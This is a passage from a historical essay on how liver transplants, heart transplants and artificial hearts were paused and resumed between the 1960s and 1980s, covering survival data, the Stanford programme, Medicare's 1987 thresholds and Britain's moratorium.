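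Starzl then moved to the University of Pittsburgh, where his first four adult patients died within 22 days. A local radio station asked its listeners whether the programme should close, and all 54 of the hospital's medical residents and interns signed a resolution against the programme. The start was almost as bad as in 1963, but this time Starzl had the 11 Colorado survivors as evidence that the operation could work, and he carried on. Of the next 22 patients, 19 survived long term.

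### The 1983 consensus conference

Liver transplantation had no formal outside review until 1983, and Starzl himself prompted that review. Government agencies classed the operation as experimental, so nobody was obliged to pay the hospital bills. In December 1981 Starzl took the problem to C. Everett Koop, soon to be confirmed as US Surgeon General, who arranged for the National Institutes of Health to hold a consensus conference. An expert panel met from 20 to 23 June 1983 to hear the evidence, including results from four European centres.

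Starzl and his colleagues argued that more than the occasional surgeon could now perform the operation, that doctors knew which patients needed it, and that the results justified the effort and expense. According to Hann and Neuberger, the conference considered 296 patients treated since 1963. One-year survival was 33% up to the end of 1979 and 70% among 40 patients treated between 1980 and 1982. The comparison was not controlled, and the surgeons had gained experience as well as a new drug, cyclosporine. No one ever ran a randomised trial of the drug in liver patients. Starzl had opposed one as unethical because he was already convinced that the drug was better.

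The panel concluded that doctors could consider a transplant for most patients close to death from liver disease, and that the operation was now a clinical service. It did not settle who should pay or how many donor livers the country would need. New centres still opened quickly, and surgeons around the world now transplant more than 40,000 livers a year. The panel gave the operation the outside approval it had lacked in 1967, but only after surgeons had been doing it for 16 years.

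### Whether the 1967 restart was legitimate

The decision to resume was reasonable given what the team knew at the time. They had identified the main cause of the Denver deaths and found a way to avoid it. Dogs had lived for years with transplanted livers, and kidney patients had done well on a stronger combination of drugs. The children they treated would soon have died without a transplant, and Starzl had published his earlier failures in enough detail for others to judge them.

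The team overlooked one lesson from 1963, when two of the first patients turned out to have cancer beyond the liver. Starzl still regarded liver cancer as an ideal reason for a transplant, and he chose a child with cancer as the first patient of the new series. An independent reviewer might have noticed this. The reviewer might also have asked why the trial should go ahead on children when the university's own physicians would not refer adults, and what results would make the team stop again.

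The transplants from 1969 to 1979 are harder to defend without hindsight. Starzl had called the operation impractical, two-thirds of his patients died within a year, and for most of that time neither he nor Calne had a better drug in sight. The patients had no alternative and some recovered completely, which is a serious argument for continuing. But without cyclosporine, which nobody could have counted on in 1967, liver transplantation would probably not have become an accepted treatment.

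## Heart transplantation, 1967 to 1971: why most programmes stopped

Liver replacement stopped in 1964 once three teams refrained from operating. Heart transplantation was a much bigger field. *Heart Transplant* counts 166 operations by 64 teams in 24 countries between 1968 and 1970, but only ten centres still active in 1970. The others had stopped separately, without an order, a vote or an agreed date.

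### The rush of 1968

Reporters from around the world reached Cape Town within 48 hours of Christiaan Barnard's first transplant in December 1967. Within three weeks he was on magazine covers abroad, and the *South African Medical Journal* had printed his report of the operation. Barnard's second patient, the dentist Philip Blaiberg, went home, wrote a book and went swimming on the first anniversary of his transplant. Brink and Hassoulas (2009), in *The first human heart transplant and further advances in cardiac transplantation*, suggest that Blaiberg did more than anything else to make doctors hopeful about the operation.

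The rush took a few months to start. Surgeons did the sixth transplant in mid-February 1968 and roughly the tenth on 3 May. By the first week of December they had done 95, an average of one every two or three days since May. Counts for the whole of 1968 range from 102 to 105.

Prestige attracted cities and governments as well as surgeons. Jean Drapeau, the mayor of Montreal, suggested that the world's heart transplant teams meet in his city, and the government of Quebec hosted them in June 1969. Drapeau was in Europe at the time, promoting Montreal's Olympic bid. The proceedings, *La transplantation cardiaque* (1970), show what the surgeons knew as the field was shrinking. Rivalry between countries mattered too. When a US Senate subcommittee considered a commission to study medical research, Barnard warned that if the commission controlled American doctors, "they would never be able to catch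 up with me".

Many hospitals were also able to do the operation. Norman Shumway and Richard Lower had worked out the technique on dogs at Stanford University, and teams that did open-heart surgery already had the machines and most of the skills. Åke Senning, who did the first Swiss transplant in 1969, told an interviewer, "You just have to sew." James Hardy of Mississippi, who had put a chimpanzee's heart into a dying man in 1964, told the Montreal meeting that the stitching was easier in people than in dogs because human tissues are larger and tougher.

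Keeping the patient alive afterwards was much harder. Doctors diagnosed rejection mainly from electrocardiograms, which revealed it only once the damage was severe. They could also confuse it with infection, which needs the opposite treatment. Barnard's team took shadows on the lungs of his first patient, Louis Washkansky, for a sign of rejection and increased his immunosuppression, which made his pneumonia worse. Charles Dubost, a Paris surgeon with two long-term survivors, advised testing such patients at least every other day and doubted they could ever do without their medical team.

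Few teams did enough heart transplants to become good at them. Houston had done 20 by June 1969, a 1970 report from Stanford covered 20, and Montreal did nine. That leaves 117 operations for the other 61 teams, an average of fewer than two each.

### How the results became known

| Year of operation | Transplants | Alive after 1 month | Alive after 1 year | Alive after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
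| 1968 | 102 | 54 (53%) | 19 (19%) | 10 (10%) |
| 1969 | 48 | 28 (58%) | 7 (15%) | 6 (13%) |
| 1970 | 16 | 10 (63%) | 4 (25%) | 3 (19%) |
| Total | 166 | 92 (55%) | 30 (18%) | 19 (11%) |

These figures on how the operations turned out come from Brink and Hassoulas, and nobody had them in 1968. Surgeons and the public instead had a running count of recipients still alive, which was misleading while the number of operations was growing.

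In December 1968, Time's *Transplants* reported that almost exactly half of the 93 recipients were alive. It added that some had received their hearts too recently to judge their chances, and that newspapers were reporting another death almost daily. By August 1969, Time counted 29 survivors among 141 patients, about a fifth. At the end of 1970, according to EBSCO, 23 recipients were alive after 166 transplants, about a seventh. Survival at one month was rising slightly, so the operation had not become more dangerous. During the boom, a steady supply of new patients had kept the share of recipients alive high. Once surgeons slowed down, fewer new patients offset the deaths of earlier ones, so the figures looked worst after most of the operations were over.

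Jonsen's figure of 10 survivors among 160 in June 1970 is therefore probably too low. Columbia University's *50 Years of Heart Transplants* gives 24 survivors of 170, which is close to the EBSCO count. Ten patients from 1968 lived for two years, and someone may have confused that number with the total alive in June 1970.

Surgeons were slow to pool their results. The American College of Surgeons approved a registry in June 1968, and the following month Barnard agreed to run another from Cape Town. The Americans did not settle how theirs would work until January 1969, and Barnard then dropped his. John Bergan and Donald Kayhoe presented the American registry's first survival estimates at the Montreal meeting in June 1969, by which time surgeons had done more than 130 transplants. Estimated survival was 52% at 28 days, 31% at three months, 15% at six months and 7% at nine months.

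Surgeons had begun with a count that made the operation look better than it was. Bergan and Kayhoe produced the first proper statistics, using an actuarial method that counts each patient for as long as doctors have followed them. This method can estimate survival before every patient reaches the same anniversary, but the later figures rest on very few people. The results probably made the operation look worse than it was. The nine-month estimate turned out too low, since 18% of patients eventually lived for a full year.

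One cause of death, chronic rejection, took months to appear because the arteries of the new heart narrowed gradually. Lower, who by then worked in Richmond, Virginia, told the meeting that tissue from patients who had died more than three months after surgery showed an alarming amount of it. He and others had seen it in dogs a couple of years earlier and had hoped that it would not happen in people, or that better drugs would prevent it. Most of the 1968 patients received their hearts before anyone could have known that these hopes were wrong.

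Poor record-keeping made the problem worse. Yves Morin, who wrote the foreword to *La transplantation cardiaque*, thought that more than 130 operations had yielded rather little firm knowledge. Teams had rarely planned their studies in advance or paused to reassess their results, and the teams with the most patients did not necessarily have the patients who survived longest.

### An early call for a moratorium

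Some doctors asked for a stop before the boom began. In early 1968, at a meeting of the American College of Cardiology in San Francisco, the college's new president, George Burch, and two other cardiologists, Eliot Corday and Simon Dack, called for a moratorium of at least three months. Time reported that Barnard, when asked whether he would observe it, replied, "No, I would not." The surgeon Walton Lillehei, one of his former teachers, said that such decisions belonged to those doing the work, not to "self-appointed critics".

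Surgeons did few transplants over the next couple of months, but probably not because of Burch. Barnard, for example, was waiting for Blaiberg to go home and free the sterile rooms. Physicians had ended Henry Souttar's valve surgery in 1925 by sending him no more patients, but cardiologists did not act together in this way in 1968, and many belonged to transplant teams themselves.

The Board on Medicine of the National Academy of Sciences took a milder position. It considered experimental heart transplants appropriate but wanted to keep out teams without enough experience or suitable facilities. The advice was sensible, given how few operations most teams went on to do, but the board could not enforce it. Barnard later recalled, however, that when 13 transplant teams met in Cape Town in July 1968, they decided to accept all patients, whatever their age or illness.

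### Montreal, Houston and the rest

The Montreal Heart Institute suspended its programme in January 1969. Its surgeons had operated on nine patients between 31 May and 29 November 1968. The first died within two days, when a damaged donor heart failed, and another died on about the eleventh day. The other seven lived between 38 and 156 days. The last patient, who survived for 106 days, was still alive when the institute stopped, so it acted before it had its final result and five months before the registry published any figures.

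By June all nine were dead. Pierre Grondin and Gilles Lepage, who had led the work, wanted closer tissue matches between donor and patient. They also wanted a test of whether a batch of antilymphocyte globulin, the drug Starzl's team had developed, was working. Such a test would let them cut the doses of steroids, which they regarded as the main cause of death after rejection. These were reasonable research goals, but the two surgeons named no survival rate at which the institute would start again.

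They also could not be sure that these were the right goals. In Montreal, patients with better-matched hearts had lived longer, and Denton Cooley reported the same from Houston, but Lower saw no close relationship between matching and survival among his four patients. With so few cases at each hospital, nobody could tell who was right. Alexander Heggtveit, a pathologist at the meeting, had found bleeding or dead tissue in many hearts from people who had died of brain damage, so some of what doctors took for rejection might have been there before the transplant.

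Cooley ran the busiest programme in the world. In *Human Cardiac Transplantation*, Cooley, Bloodwell and colleagues (1969) described 18 transplants in 17 patients and still presented the operation as possible relief for people with no other treatment. A month later, Cooley reported 20 transplants in 19 patients, of whom 16 had died. Infection had killed five, chronic rejection five and acute rejection three. One of the three survivors had received a heart only three days earlier, so surgeons in Houston were still operating about five months after the Montreal programme had stopped.

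In *Transplant innovation and ethical challenges*, Cooley recalls that the early results impressed his team, and that they got the discouraging news only after 15 or 20 transplants. "As a result, our group in Houston, like others, declared a moratorium," he writes, without giving a date. His account fits the figures from the time. Five of his patients died of chronic rejection four to seven months after surgery, and by then the team had operated on many more.

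The Montreal meeting did not call a halt. Every team invited was represented, and the participants agreed to meet again in Paris in 1970. But the mood had changed. Barnard said that surgeons had now seen "how poor our results are" and proposed an age limit for patients. Two months later, when Blaiberg died, Time reported that teams around the world were "marking time" until someone found a better way to control rejection.

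### Whether the American Medical Association called for a stop

Montreal stopped transplanting hearts in January 1969, and surgeons worldwide did fewer than half as many transplants that year as in 1968. These dates do not fit the statement in *Heart Transplant* that most major centres abandoned their programmes after the American Medical Association recommended a moratorium in 1970.

There is little evidence that the association recommended a halt. In a foreword published in 1970, Morin says that more than forty teams took up the operation together and then gave it up together, but mentions no recommendation. Jonsen, writing in the association's own ethics journal, describes surgeons stopping voluntarily. The association took part in the January 1969 meeting that planned the registry, so it helped to count the results. Barnard argued in 1970 against curbing transplants, which shows that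 he felt pressure to stop, but not that the pressure came from a formal resolution. Any recommendation by the association is unconfirmed and would have come too late to explain the decline. Britain came closer to an official stop, because by the late 1970s its Department of Health was deciding which centres could start programmes, according to *Follow Your Heart*.

### Why the teams gave up

Most programmes stopped mainly because patients died, but the death rate alone cannot explain when they stopped. Patients treated in 1968 did about as badly as those treated in 1969. By 1969, surgeons knew more because enough time had passed for the first patients to die of slower complications and for teams to compare results.

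A shortage of donors made matters worse. Eleven patients whom Stanford had accepted for transplants died before a heart became available, surviving for a month on average. Science News' *50 years ago, doctors lamented a dearth of organ donors* (2019) reprints part of a March 1969 magazine report on the low supply of organs. Morin blamed newspapers for the shortage. Some had published details of a donor's condition against the family's wishes, and he believed this had made people less willing to donate kidneys as well as hearts. If he was right, publicity contributed to both the start and the end of the boom.

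The evidence on referrals is weaker, because nobody seems to have counted them. Surgeons were becoming more selective. Barnard had an age limit, and Cooley suspected that patients with disease of the heart muscle might reject a new heart for the same reason they had lost the old one. At the Montreal meeting, Arthur Vineberg, a surgeon who treated failing hearts by giving them a new blood supply, asked how teams knew that a heart was beyond repair before they removed it. Questions like his gave cardiologists a reason to send some patients elsewhere.

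Disputes over brain death probably did little to stop the operation. Surgeons wanted to remove a donor's heart while it was still beating, but the law in most places did not yet recognise brain death. A Harvard committee proposed criteria for brain death in 1968, and later that year Time reported that most of the transplant surgeons gathered in New York accepted the practice. Jonsen also concludes that the debate did not halt transplantation. Some surgeons returned to the operation several years before a US presidential commission proposed a uniform legal definition of death in 1981, so they had not been waiting for one.

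Cost worried politicians more than surgeons. Senator Abraham Ribicoff asked Barnard why doctors alone should decide about immensely expensive operations that the public paid for. Barnard replied that the public also paid for wars but left the decisions to generals. Neither man gave a figure. Long-term care must have strained hospitals, given how often patients needed tests, but there is little sign that lack of money closed any major programme.

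Stopping was also easy for most teams. A hospital that had done one or two transplants could stop without announcing a decision or dismissing anyone. It had already had the publicity of a first operation, and a second would bring less attention and, most likely, another death in the newspapers. This would help explain how dozens of teams stopped within about two years without any agreement between them. Many of them may therefore never have thought of themselves as joining a moratorium.

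### The teams that continued

Heart transplantation never stopped worldwide. At least four centres continued, and their work in the 1970s prepared the operation's return. *History of Heart Transplantation* names them as Cape Town, Stanford, Richmond and the Pitié-Salpêtrière hospital in Paris, as do Brink and Hassoulas. Other accounts differ. Morin wrote in 1970 that the teams had given up, apparently for good, while Cooley and Jonsen both remember Stanford as the only major centre that went on.

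Better results explain some of the decisions to continue. In June 1969, six of Stanford's 14 patients were alive, compared with three of 19 in Houston and none in Montreal. But Lower's team in Richmond had lost at least three of its four patients, and the first patient at the Pitié-Salpêtrière had lived for only 53 hours. Shumway and Lower had spent years studying transplantation in the laboratory before operating on patients, so they had more reason than most surgeons to treat the early deaths as a stage in a long project.

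After Blaiberg's death, Barnard defended his decision by pointing out that his five transplant patients had lived for an average of 220 days, while patients in Cape Town and at Stanford who had died waiting for a heart had lived for only 30. He called this an improvement of about 600%. The comparison exaggerates the benefit. Blaiberg alone contributed 594 of the recipients' combined 1,101 days. Patients also had to survive until a donor appeared to receive a heart, so those who died quickest were more likely to end up in the untreated group. Still, some recipients clearly gained months or years. Barnard argued in 1970 that withdrawing from the field would itself be "professionally unethical", and no one had the authority to overrule him.

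## How heart transplantation returned, 1970 to 1987

Surgeons around the world did only ten heart transplants in 1971, according to *History of Heart Transplantation*. In 1985, American surgeons alone did about 719, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Strict Rules Proposed for Medicare Compensation in Heart Transplants*. Much of what surgeons learned in between came from one hospital that had kept doing transplants throughout.

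### The hospitals that carried on

Four heart transplant programmes operated through the 1970s, led by Norman Shumway at Stanford, Richard Lower in Richmond, Christian Cabrol in Paris, and Christiaan Barnard's brother Marius in Cape Town. Stanford's was the largest, and its surgeons did 15 of the world's 27 transplants in 1974.

The Stanford team knew that many doctors wanted it to stop. "We just ignored it all," recalls John Schroeder, then a junior cardiologist, in Stanford Medicine's *Magical moment*, an article from the university's own magazine. According to the article, the American Heart Association led a call for a moratorium in December 1970, and every major institution except Stanford complied. *Heart Transplant* names the American Medical Association instead, and this discrepancy is one more reason to doubt that a formal recommendation stopped the field.

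Shumway's team could ignore its critics because others kept supporting it. Schroeder helped write the grant applications that paid for the research. Money also came from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. Discoveries in Health Policy (2015), a blog that summarises the official notices, reports that Medicare's local contractor in California paid Stanford's claims for several years before head office looked into them. The law could have ended Shumway's work at the start. After his first transplant, the county coroner threatened to charge him with murder, but the district attorney refused to prosecute. California had no statute recognising brain death as death until 1976.

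### How Stanford's results improved

Shumway's first patient, a retired steelworker named Mike Kasperak, lived for 15 days after his operation on 6 January 1968. His lungs, liver and kidneys were already failing. Edward Stinson, who assisted at the operation and looked after him, later said that by the time Kasperak died, the new heart was probably his only working organ. Barnard's first patient, Louis Washkansky, had also been a poor candidate. Brink and Hassoulas describe him as a diabetic smoker who already had infected sores on his legs.

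Surgeons had chosen patients with the least to lose, but their deaths revealed little about whether a transplant could work. By 1971 Stanford's doctors had changed their minds about whom to treat. In *Cardiac transplantation in man. Review of first three years' experience*, Clark, Schroeder and colleagues described the ideal candidate as fairly young, with severe heart disability that had begun recently. These patients were still dying of heart failure, but the rest of the body could survive the operation.

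| Stanford patients | Number | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| January 1968 to January 1971 | 29 | 37% at one year |
| January 1971 to August 1976 | 80 | About 57% at one year |
| January 1977 to September 1978 | 38 | About 64% alive in February 1979 |
| December 1980 to June 1987, with cyclosporine | 248 | 80% at one year |

The second figure is an estimate. Hunt, Rider and colleagues (1976) reported in *Does cardiac transplantation prolong life and improve its quality?* that 52% of all 109 patients treated since 1968 survived one year. Excluding the first 29 patients raises this to about 57%, and for the most recent patients in that period it was around 66%. Stanford later reported 68% for everyone treated before cyclosporine, but this is hard to reconcile with its earlier reports. It would mean that almost nine in ten patients treated between 1976 and 1980 survived a year, a higher rate than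 with cyclosporine, the better drug.

Most of the danger came in the first three months. Hunt and colleagues found that 69 of the 109 patients lived longer than that, and that 80% of those 69 reached one year. During the early months doctors had to keep deciding whether a patient needed more or less immunosuppression, and at first they had little but electrocardiograms to guide them.

Philip Caves, a surgeon at Stanford, provided a more direct test for rejection. Using X-ray guidance, a doctor passes a long, flexible instrument with tiny jaws through a vein in the neck into the right side of the heart and removes fragments of muscle, usually three to five, from the wall between the two ventricles. A pathologist then examines them under a microscope for invading white blood cells and dying muscle cells. Surgeons in Japan had used a stiffer version of the instrument in 1962. *Heart Transplant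 Rejection* (Farcas, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) dates Caves's proposal to 1973 and Stanford's routine use of biopsy to 1974. The procedure can puncture the heart, and even experienced teams cause a major complication in about 1% of cases. But it can reveal rejection before the heart begins to fail, and a clean result gives doctors a reason not to increase drugs that might lead to a fatal infection.

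The team also found a way to use more donors. In 1968 Stinson had fetched Kasperak's donor by ambulance, with her heart still beating, so that surgeons could operate on both patients in adjoining rooms. From 1977 Stanford surgeons began removing hearts at distant hospitals and bringing them back chilled. *Distant Heart Procurement for Transplantation Surgery* (Watson, Reitz and colleagues, 1979) compared 19 such hearts with 20 removed at Stanford. The distant hearts went without blood for about two and a half hours, and the local ones for 52 minutes. By February 1979, 32% of the patients who received distant hearts had died, compared with 40% of those who received local hearts. There was no sign that the distant hearts did worse, though the groups were too small to show that they did better.

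Nobody can say how much each change contributed, because Stanford introduced them over the same few years, along with an antibody drug made in rabbits, and ran no controlled comparison. Careful selection of patients would have raised the survival rate even if treatment had stayed the same. Cyclosporine can explain only part of the improvement, because Stanford first gave it to heart patients in December 1980, when one-year survival had already risen from 37% to about two-thirds. The drug then helped to raise it to 80%. Neither biopsy nor cyclosporine cured chronic rejection. Among 85 one-year survivors whose coronary arteries Stanford's doctors examined every year, 21 developed coronary disease.

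### Whether the field recovered because of the pause

These results suggest that heart transplantation may have returned because one careful team refused to join the pause, which is awkward for anyone who admires the other surgeons' restraint.

Survival improved at Stanford, which kept operating, and its surgeons could not have learned whom to select, or how to read a biopsy, from dogs alone. Surgeons who wanted to start or restart a programme went to Stanford. Terence English, who later revived the operation in Britain, visited for a week in 1973 and used Stanford's protocol as his main guide. The Brazilian surgeon Noedir Stolf spent three and a half months there in 1977 and bought a biopsy instrument from its maker. The teams that stopped have no comparable record from the pause. Montreal's surgeons had been waiting for closer tissue matching and a test for antilymphocyte globulin, but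 neither revived the operation.

The general stop did some good. If all 64 teams had carried on, most would have done too few operations to become skilled and would have used up scarce donor hearts with poor results. Stanford also benefited from having fewer competitors. In 1971 *Life* magazine described Shumway as the last runner in an abandoned race and wrote that he "could afford to take all the time he needed". With dozens of competitors, he would have had less time to learn from each patient before somebody else tried the next idea, though it is hard to prove that he would have done worse.

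Cyclosporine came from a drug company and from kidney and liver surgeons, so it would have reached heart surgeons even if Shumway had stopped. But without Stanford's work, they would have begun using it in 1980 with the methods of 1969. Continuing to operate did not guarantee progress, however. The two leading liver teams also operated throughout the 1970s, and their results stayed poor until cyclosporine arrived. Unlike them, Stanford's team found several things it could improve with the drugs it had.

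On balance, heart transplantation recovered more because Stanford continued than because the other teams stopped. Stopping limited the harm but produced little of the knowledge surgeons needed to resume.

It is not clear that anyone could have written a sensible exemption for Stanford in 1970. Barnard would certainly have asked for one too. About 37% of Stanford's first 29 patients lived for a year, compared with roughly 14% of patients everywhere else, but no one had complete one-year figures for those patients until 1972. The team's eight years of published work on dogs was a better reason to trust it at the time, but Lower had taken part in much of that work and his first results in Richmond were poor.

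An exemption also puts the risk on one hospital's patients. Stanford's early transplants helped later patients do better, but about 18 of the first 29 recipients died within a year. Those recipients had little chance without a transplant. Nobody outside the team had specified what results would require Shumway to stop.

### Medicare tries to exempt Stanford

In November 1979 the American government tried something close to an exemption. The Health Care Financing Administration, which ran Medicare, agreed to pay provisionally for heart transplants at Stanford alone. A federal study of Stanford's results had been fairly favourable, and officials planned to keep reviewing the matter.

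This arrangement lasted seven months. In March 1980 an administrative law judge ruled that Medicare must also pay for a transplant at the University of Arizona, for a patient backed by Senator Barry Goldwater. Government lawyers admitted that the law did not clearly allow Medicare to pay for an operation at one hospital but not at another. Medicare then withdrew coverage everywhere from 13 June, except for patients who had already had a transplant or been accepted for one. Patricia Harris, the health secretary, said the new decision would be the first to consider cost-effectiveness as well as safety and benefit.

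For a hospital without grants or rich patients, withdrawing payment could have much the same effect as banning the operation. Other insurers were also refusing to pay. In April 1982, a 39-year-old woman married to an airman received a heart in St Louis. OASD(HA)'s *OASD HA Case File 84 34* (1984) records that the military's insurance programme refused to pay for the transplant because it was still experimental, and also refused to cover her later complications.

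In January 1981 Medicare invited hospitals to join what became the National Heart Transplantation Study. Expert panels would choose the hospitals, which had to supply data on their patients. In return, Medicare would pay for about 15 transplants over 18 months. Officials wanted to examine the social, economic and ethical issues as well as the medical results. They advised hospitals to count an age above 50 strongly against a patient. Six centres took part. Roger Evans and his colleagues at Battelle, a research organisation, studied 441 people who had received hearts between 1968 and June 1983. Of these, 152 were still alive.

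The study did not randomly assign patients to surgery or other care, and it covered such a long period that it combined the disastrous results of 1968 with those of patients on cyclosporine. But it gave the government results from several hospitals, collected by people other than the surgeons. Heart surgeons waited more than six years from the start of the study to the final rule, while liver surgeons had won official approval after a four-day conference in 1983.

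Politics accounts for part of the delay. In May 1985 Health Secretary Margaret Heckler announced that her department was considering coverage of heart transplants. Senator Albert Gore replied that the government was causing deaths by denying coverage for no good reason, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985). The Boston cardiologist Ward Casscells wrote in 1986 that the Reagan administration had blocked an announcement by Heckler at the last moment. Her successor made one in June 1986.

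Hospitals in most of the country had resumed heart transplants by the time Medicare published its conditions. Casscells counted 11 American heart transplant centres in 1983 and more than 80 in 1985. A few places held back. Massachusetts General Hospital decided several times against a programme because it judged that the money would do more good elsewhere, and in January 1984 the state's public health commissioner told another Boston hospital that it could not do New England's first heart transplant.

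### The 1987 thresholds

Medicare proposed its heart transplant rule on 17 October 1986 and made it final on 6 April 1987. The rule contained the conditions for resuming transplants that surgeons in the 1960s had never written down. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare-Approved Heart Transplant Centers* (2004) sets out the main ones.

| Condition | Minimum for approval |
|---|---|
| Recent experience | 12 transplants in each of the last two 12-month periods |
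| Earlier experience | 12 more transplants before that |
| One-year survival | 73% |
| Two-year survival | 65% |

A hospital therefore needed at least 36 transplants. It had to calculate survival from every transplant it had done since 1982, so it could not leave out its failures, but most results from before cyclosporine did not count. It could end the calculation on any date within 90 days of its application, which let it apply after a series of successful transplants.

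The survival thresholds were less exact than they look. A hospital with the minimum experience might have had only 24 patients with a full year of follow-up. It would pass if 18 of them had lived (75%) and fail if 17 had (71%). With so few patients, a hospital whose long-run survival rate was exactly 73% would fail about half the time by chance. Waiting for more patients would have reduced this problem but kept good new programmes out for longer.

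Some commenters also objected that the money should go to ordinary care, and one argued that the rule relied on 1984 data that were already out of date. Dale Renlund and his colleagues pointed out in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the volume requirement favoured the six hospitals Medicare had already funded. New hospitals had to find someone else to pay for their first 36 operations. *Heart Transplants*, a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, gives an average charge of about $115,000 for 1987. At that price, 36 operations would have cost about $4 million. Private insurers covered most of the cost of heart transplants by then, which helps to explain how new programmes survived. The proposal also excluded the drugs that patients took at home, including cyclosporine. Four days after the proposal appeared, Congress passed a law to pay for those drugs for a year.

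Stanford could not have met these conditions in the 1970s because, by its own figures, its one-year survival was below 73% until it adopted cyclosporine. Medicare could set the standard that high only because Stanford and a few other hospitals had already operated for years with worse results. The rule made sense as a test of whether a hospital was ready to offer an established operation, but applying it to the whole field in 1970 would have stopped the work that made 73% achievable.

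The rule also worked much better for approving hospitals than for stopping them once approved. CMS, as the agency is now known, told hospitals to document their "ongoing compliance" when they applied, but the rule set no survival rate that an approved hospital had to maintain. The agency had promised in 1987 to develop one but had not done so by 2004. The Office of Inspector General checked 90 approved hospitals against the original standards and found that 69 had fallen below the minimum for volume or one-year survival at least once by the end of 2000. Medicare had never withdrawn approval from any of them.

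Many of those lapses must have been due to bad luck or a shortage of donors, and the survival rates were not adjusted for how ill the patients were. The more serious failure was that officials rarely knew about the lapses. Approved hospitals were supposed to report a significant fall in experience or survival. Of 65 that answered a survey, only six had reported any change between 1997 and 2002, although a third of the 65 fell below the original standards in 2000 alone.

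### Britain's stop and Terence English's two operations

British surgeons did three heart transplants in 1968 and 1969 and then none for a decade. Donald Ross of the National Heart Hospital in London led the first attempts. *Follow Your Heart*, which English wrote with Jay Park, blames the pause mainly on Ross's failures and the hostile publicity that followed.

The history article *Considering Death* (2014) puts more weight on the third donor, Margaret Sinsbury, who died at Guy's Hospital in May 1969. Newspapers reported that doctors had "switched off" her heart. A year earlier, a conference called by the health ministries had agreed on how to certify death from the state of the brain, with safeguards for dying patients who might become donors. The Sinsbury case persuaded many people that the safeguards did not work. Disputes over death probably did little to stop heart transplants in most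 countries, but Britain seems to be an exception. The two explanations are compatible, because poor survival made it harder to defend taking a heart from a donor whose death the public doubted. Kidney donations fell as well.

The official moratorium came only in 1973, four years after the last operation. Sir George Godber, the government's Chief Medical Officer, had gathered experts who considered the operation largely experimental, and he told the regional health boards not to spend money on it. English, a newly appointed surgeon at Papworth Hospital near Cambridge, did not know this when he called his colleagues together that year to propose a transplant programme. *Follow Your Heart* calls the policy a ban. Godber's instruction covered only spending, but the health service paid for nearly all hospital care, so a surgeon would have found it hard to distinguish the instruction from a ban.

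Godber had not said what survival rate or other finding would end the moratorium. English spent the next few years transplanting pig hearts, studying how to preserve donor hearts and training staff. British doctors published formal guidance on diagnosing brain death in October 1976. The following year the government's Transplant Advisory Panel drew up strict criteria for hospitals that wanted to start heart transplants, and English applied. The panel offered no central funding and would not approve one-off operations.

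After the national panel turned English down, the Cambridge Area Health Authority, which ran the district's hospital service, authorised the British restart. Its chair, Pauline Burnett, and her officers agreed that English could use Papworth's existing facilities for his first two patients.

The first patient, Charles McHugh, was 44. While English was at another hospital removing the donor's heart, McHugh's own heart stopped. The anaesthetist warned that McHugh's brain might be damaged, but English went ahead. The new heart worked well, but McHugh never came off the ventilator and died of a lung infection after 17 days. Roy Calne, the liver surgeon who had wanted to run heart transplants in Cambridge himself, said English had set the British programme back by five years. The panel concluded that funding was not justified. English told the panel that he would operate again as soon as he had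 a donor.

In August 1979 English transplanted a heart into Keith Castle, a 52-year-old Londoner who lived for more than five years. If Burnett had allowed only one operation, the British restart would have ended with McHugh, whose death showed very little about whether heart transplants worked. Still, the panel's caution was understandable, because before Castle's operation English's only heart transplant patient had died.

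English's colleagues constrained him more than the panel did. Two Papworth cardiologists refused from the beginning to take part, one of them on moral and religious grounds, and English struggled to find patients and donors without them. By English's account, Calne once planned to transplant a heart himself while English was abroad, into a man with gangrenous feet whom English had already judged too ill. The Papworth anaesthetists and other staff had no formal power over transplant policy, but Calne could not operate without them, and the operation did not happen because they refused to assist.

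A charity, the National Heart Research Fund, paid for six more patients after Castle, and a Cambridge millionaire, David Robinson, gave £300,000 for 1981 and 1982. In October 1980 the British Transplantation Society was still complaining that Papworth was running a programme the government had neither planned nor funded. The government then commissioned a three-year study of Papworth and a second hospital, Harefield. Officials meant to examine only the costs, but English and his colleagues persuaded them to also measure how long and how well patients lived. The researchers found "little doubt" that the operation improved both, and in 1983 the government agreed to fund the two programmes properly.

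## Artificial hearts and pig organs: pauses involving companies and regulators

Before Britain agreed to fund heart transplants in 1983, a surgeon in Utah had replaced a patient's heart with a machine called the Jarvik-7. Surgeons needed a manufacturer and the FDA's permission to implant the machine, which they didn't need to transplant a human heart, so a company and a regulator helped decide whether they kept using it. Work with animal organs then raised the question of who could speak for people outside the hospital, who might catch a virus from a patient.

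### Five permanent artificial hearts

The Jarvik-7 consisted of two plastic pumps that replaced the heart's ventricles. A drive unit weighing about 300 pounds powered them with compressed air through tubes that passed through the patient's skin. Robert Jarvik and others at the University of Utah developed the device with federal research money, and Jarvik was president of Symbion, the small Salt Lake City company that made it. No animal had lived more than ten months with one when the surgeon William DeVries implanted it in Barney Clark in December 1982. Clark was dying of heart failure and, at 61, was too old for a transplant by the standards of the time.

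Clark and four others received the device as a permanent replacement. Most details below come from the House Committee on Science and Technology, which held a hearing on artificial hearts in February 1986. The final survival times for Schroeder and Haydon come from the Los Angeles Times (1987).

| Recipient | Age | Date and place | Survival | Main complications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barney Clark | 61 | December 1982, Salt Lake City | 112 days | Seizures, broken valve, infection, kidney failure |
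| William Schroeder | 52 | November 1984, Louisville | 620 days | Repeated strokes, bleeding |
| Murray Haydon | 58 | February 1985, Louisville | 488 days | Stroke, bleeding, long periods on a ventilator |
| Leif Stenberg | 53 | April 1985, Stockholm | About 7½ months | Fatal stroke |
| Jack Burcham | 62 | April 1985, Louisville | 10 days | Bleeding, kidney failure, device too big for his chest |

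Witnesses at the hearing disagreed about how many patients had had strokes, partly because some witnesses included seizures in their counts. Charles McIntosh, who chaired the FDA's advisory panel on heart devices, counted five strokes in two of the four American patients. Schroeder had four of them, the first 18 days after his operation. Clots caused three of the five strokes, and bleeding in the brain caused the other two. Doctors had little room for error, because blood tends to clot on artificial surfaces and the drugs that prevent clots make bleeding more likely.

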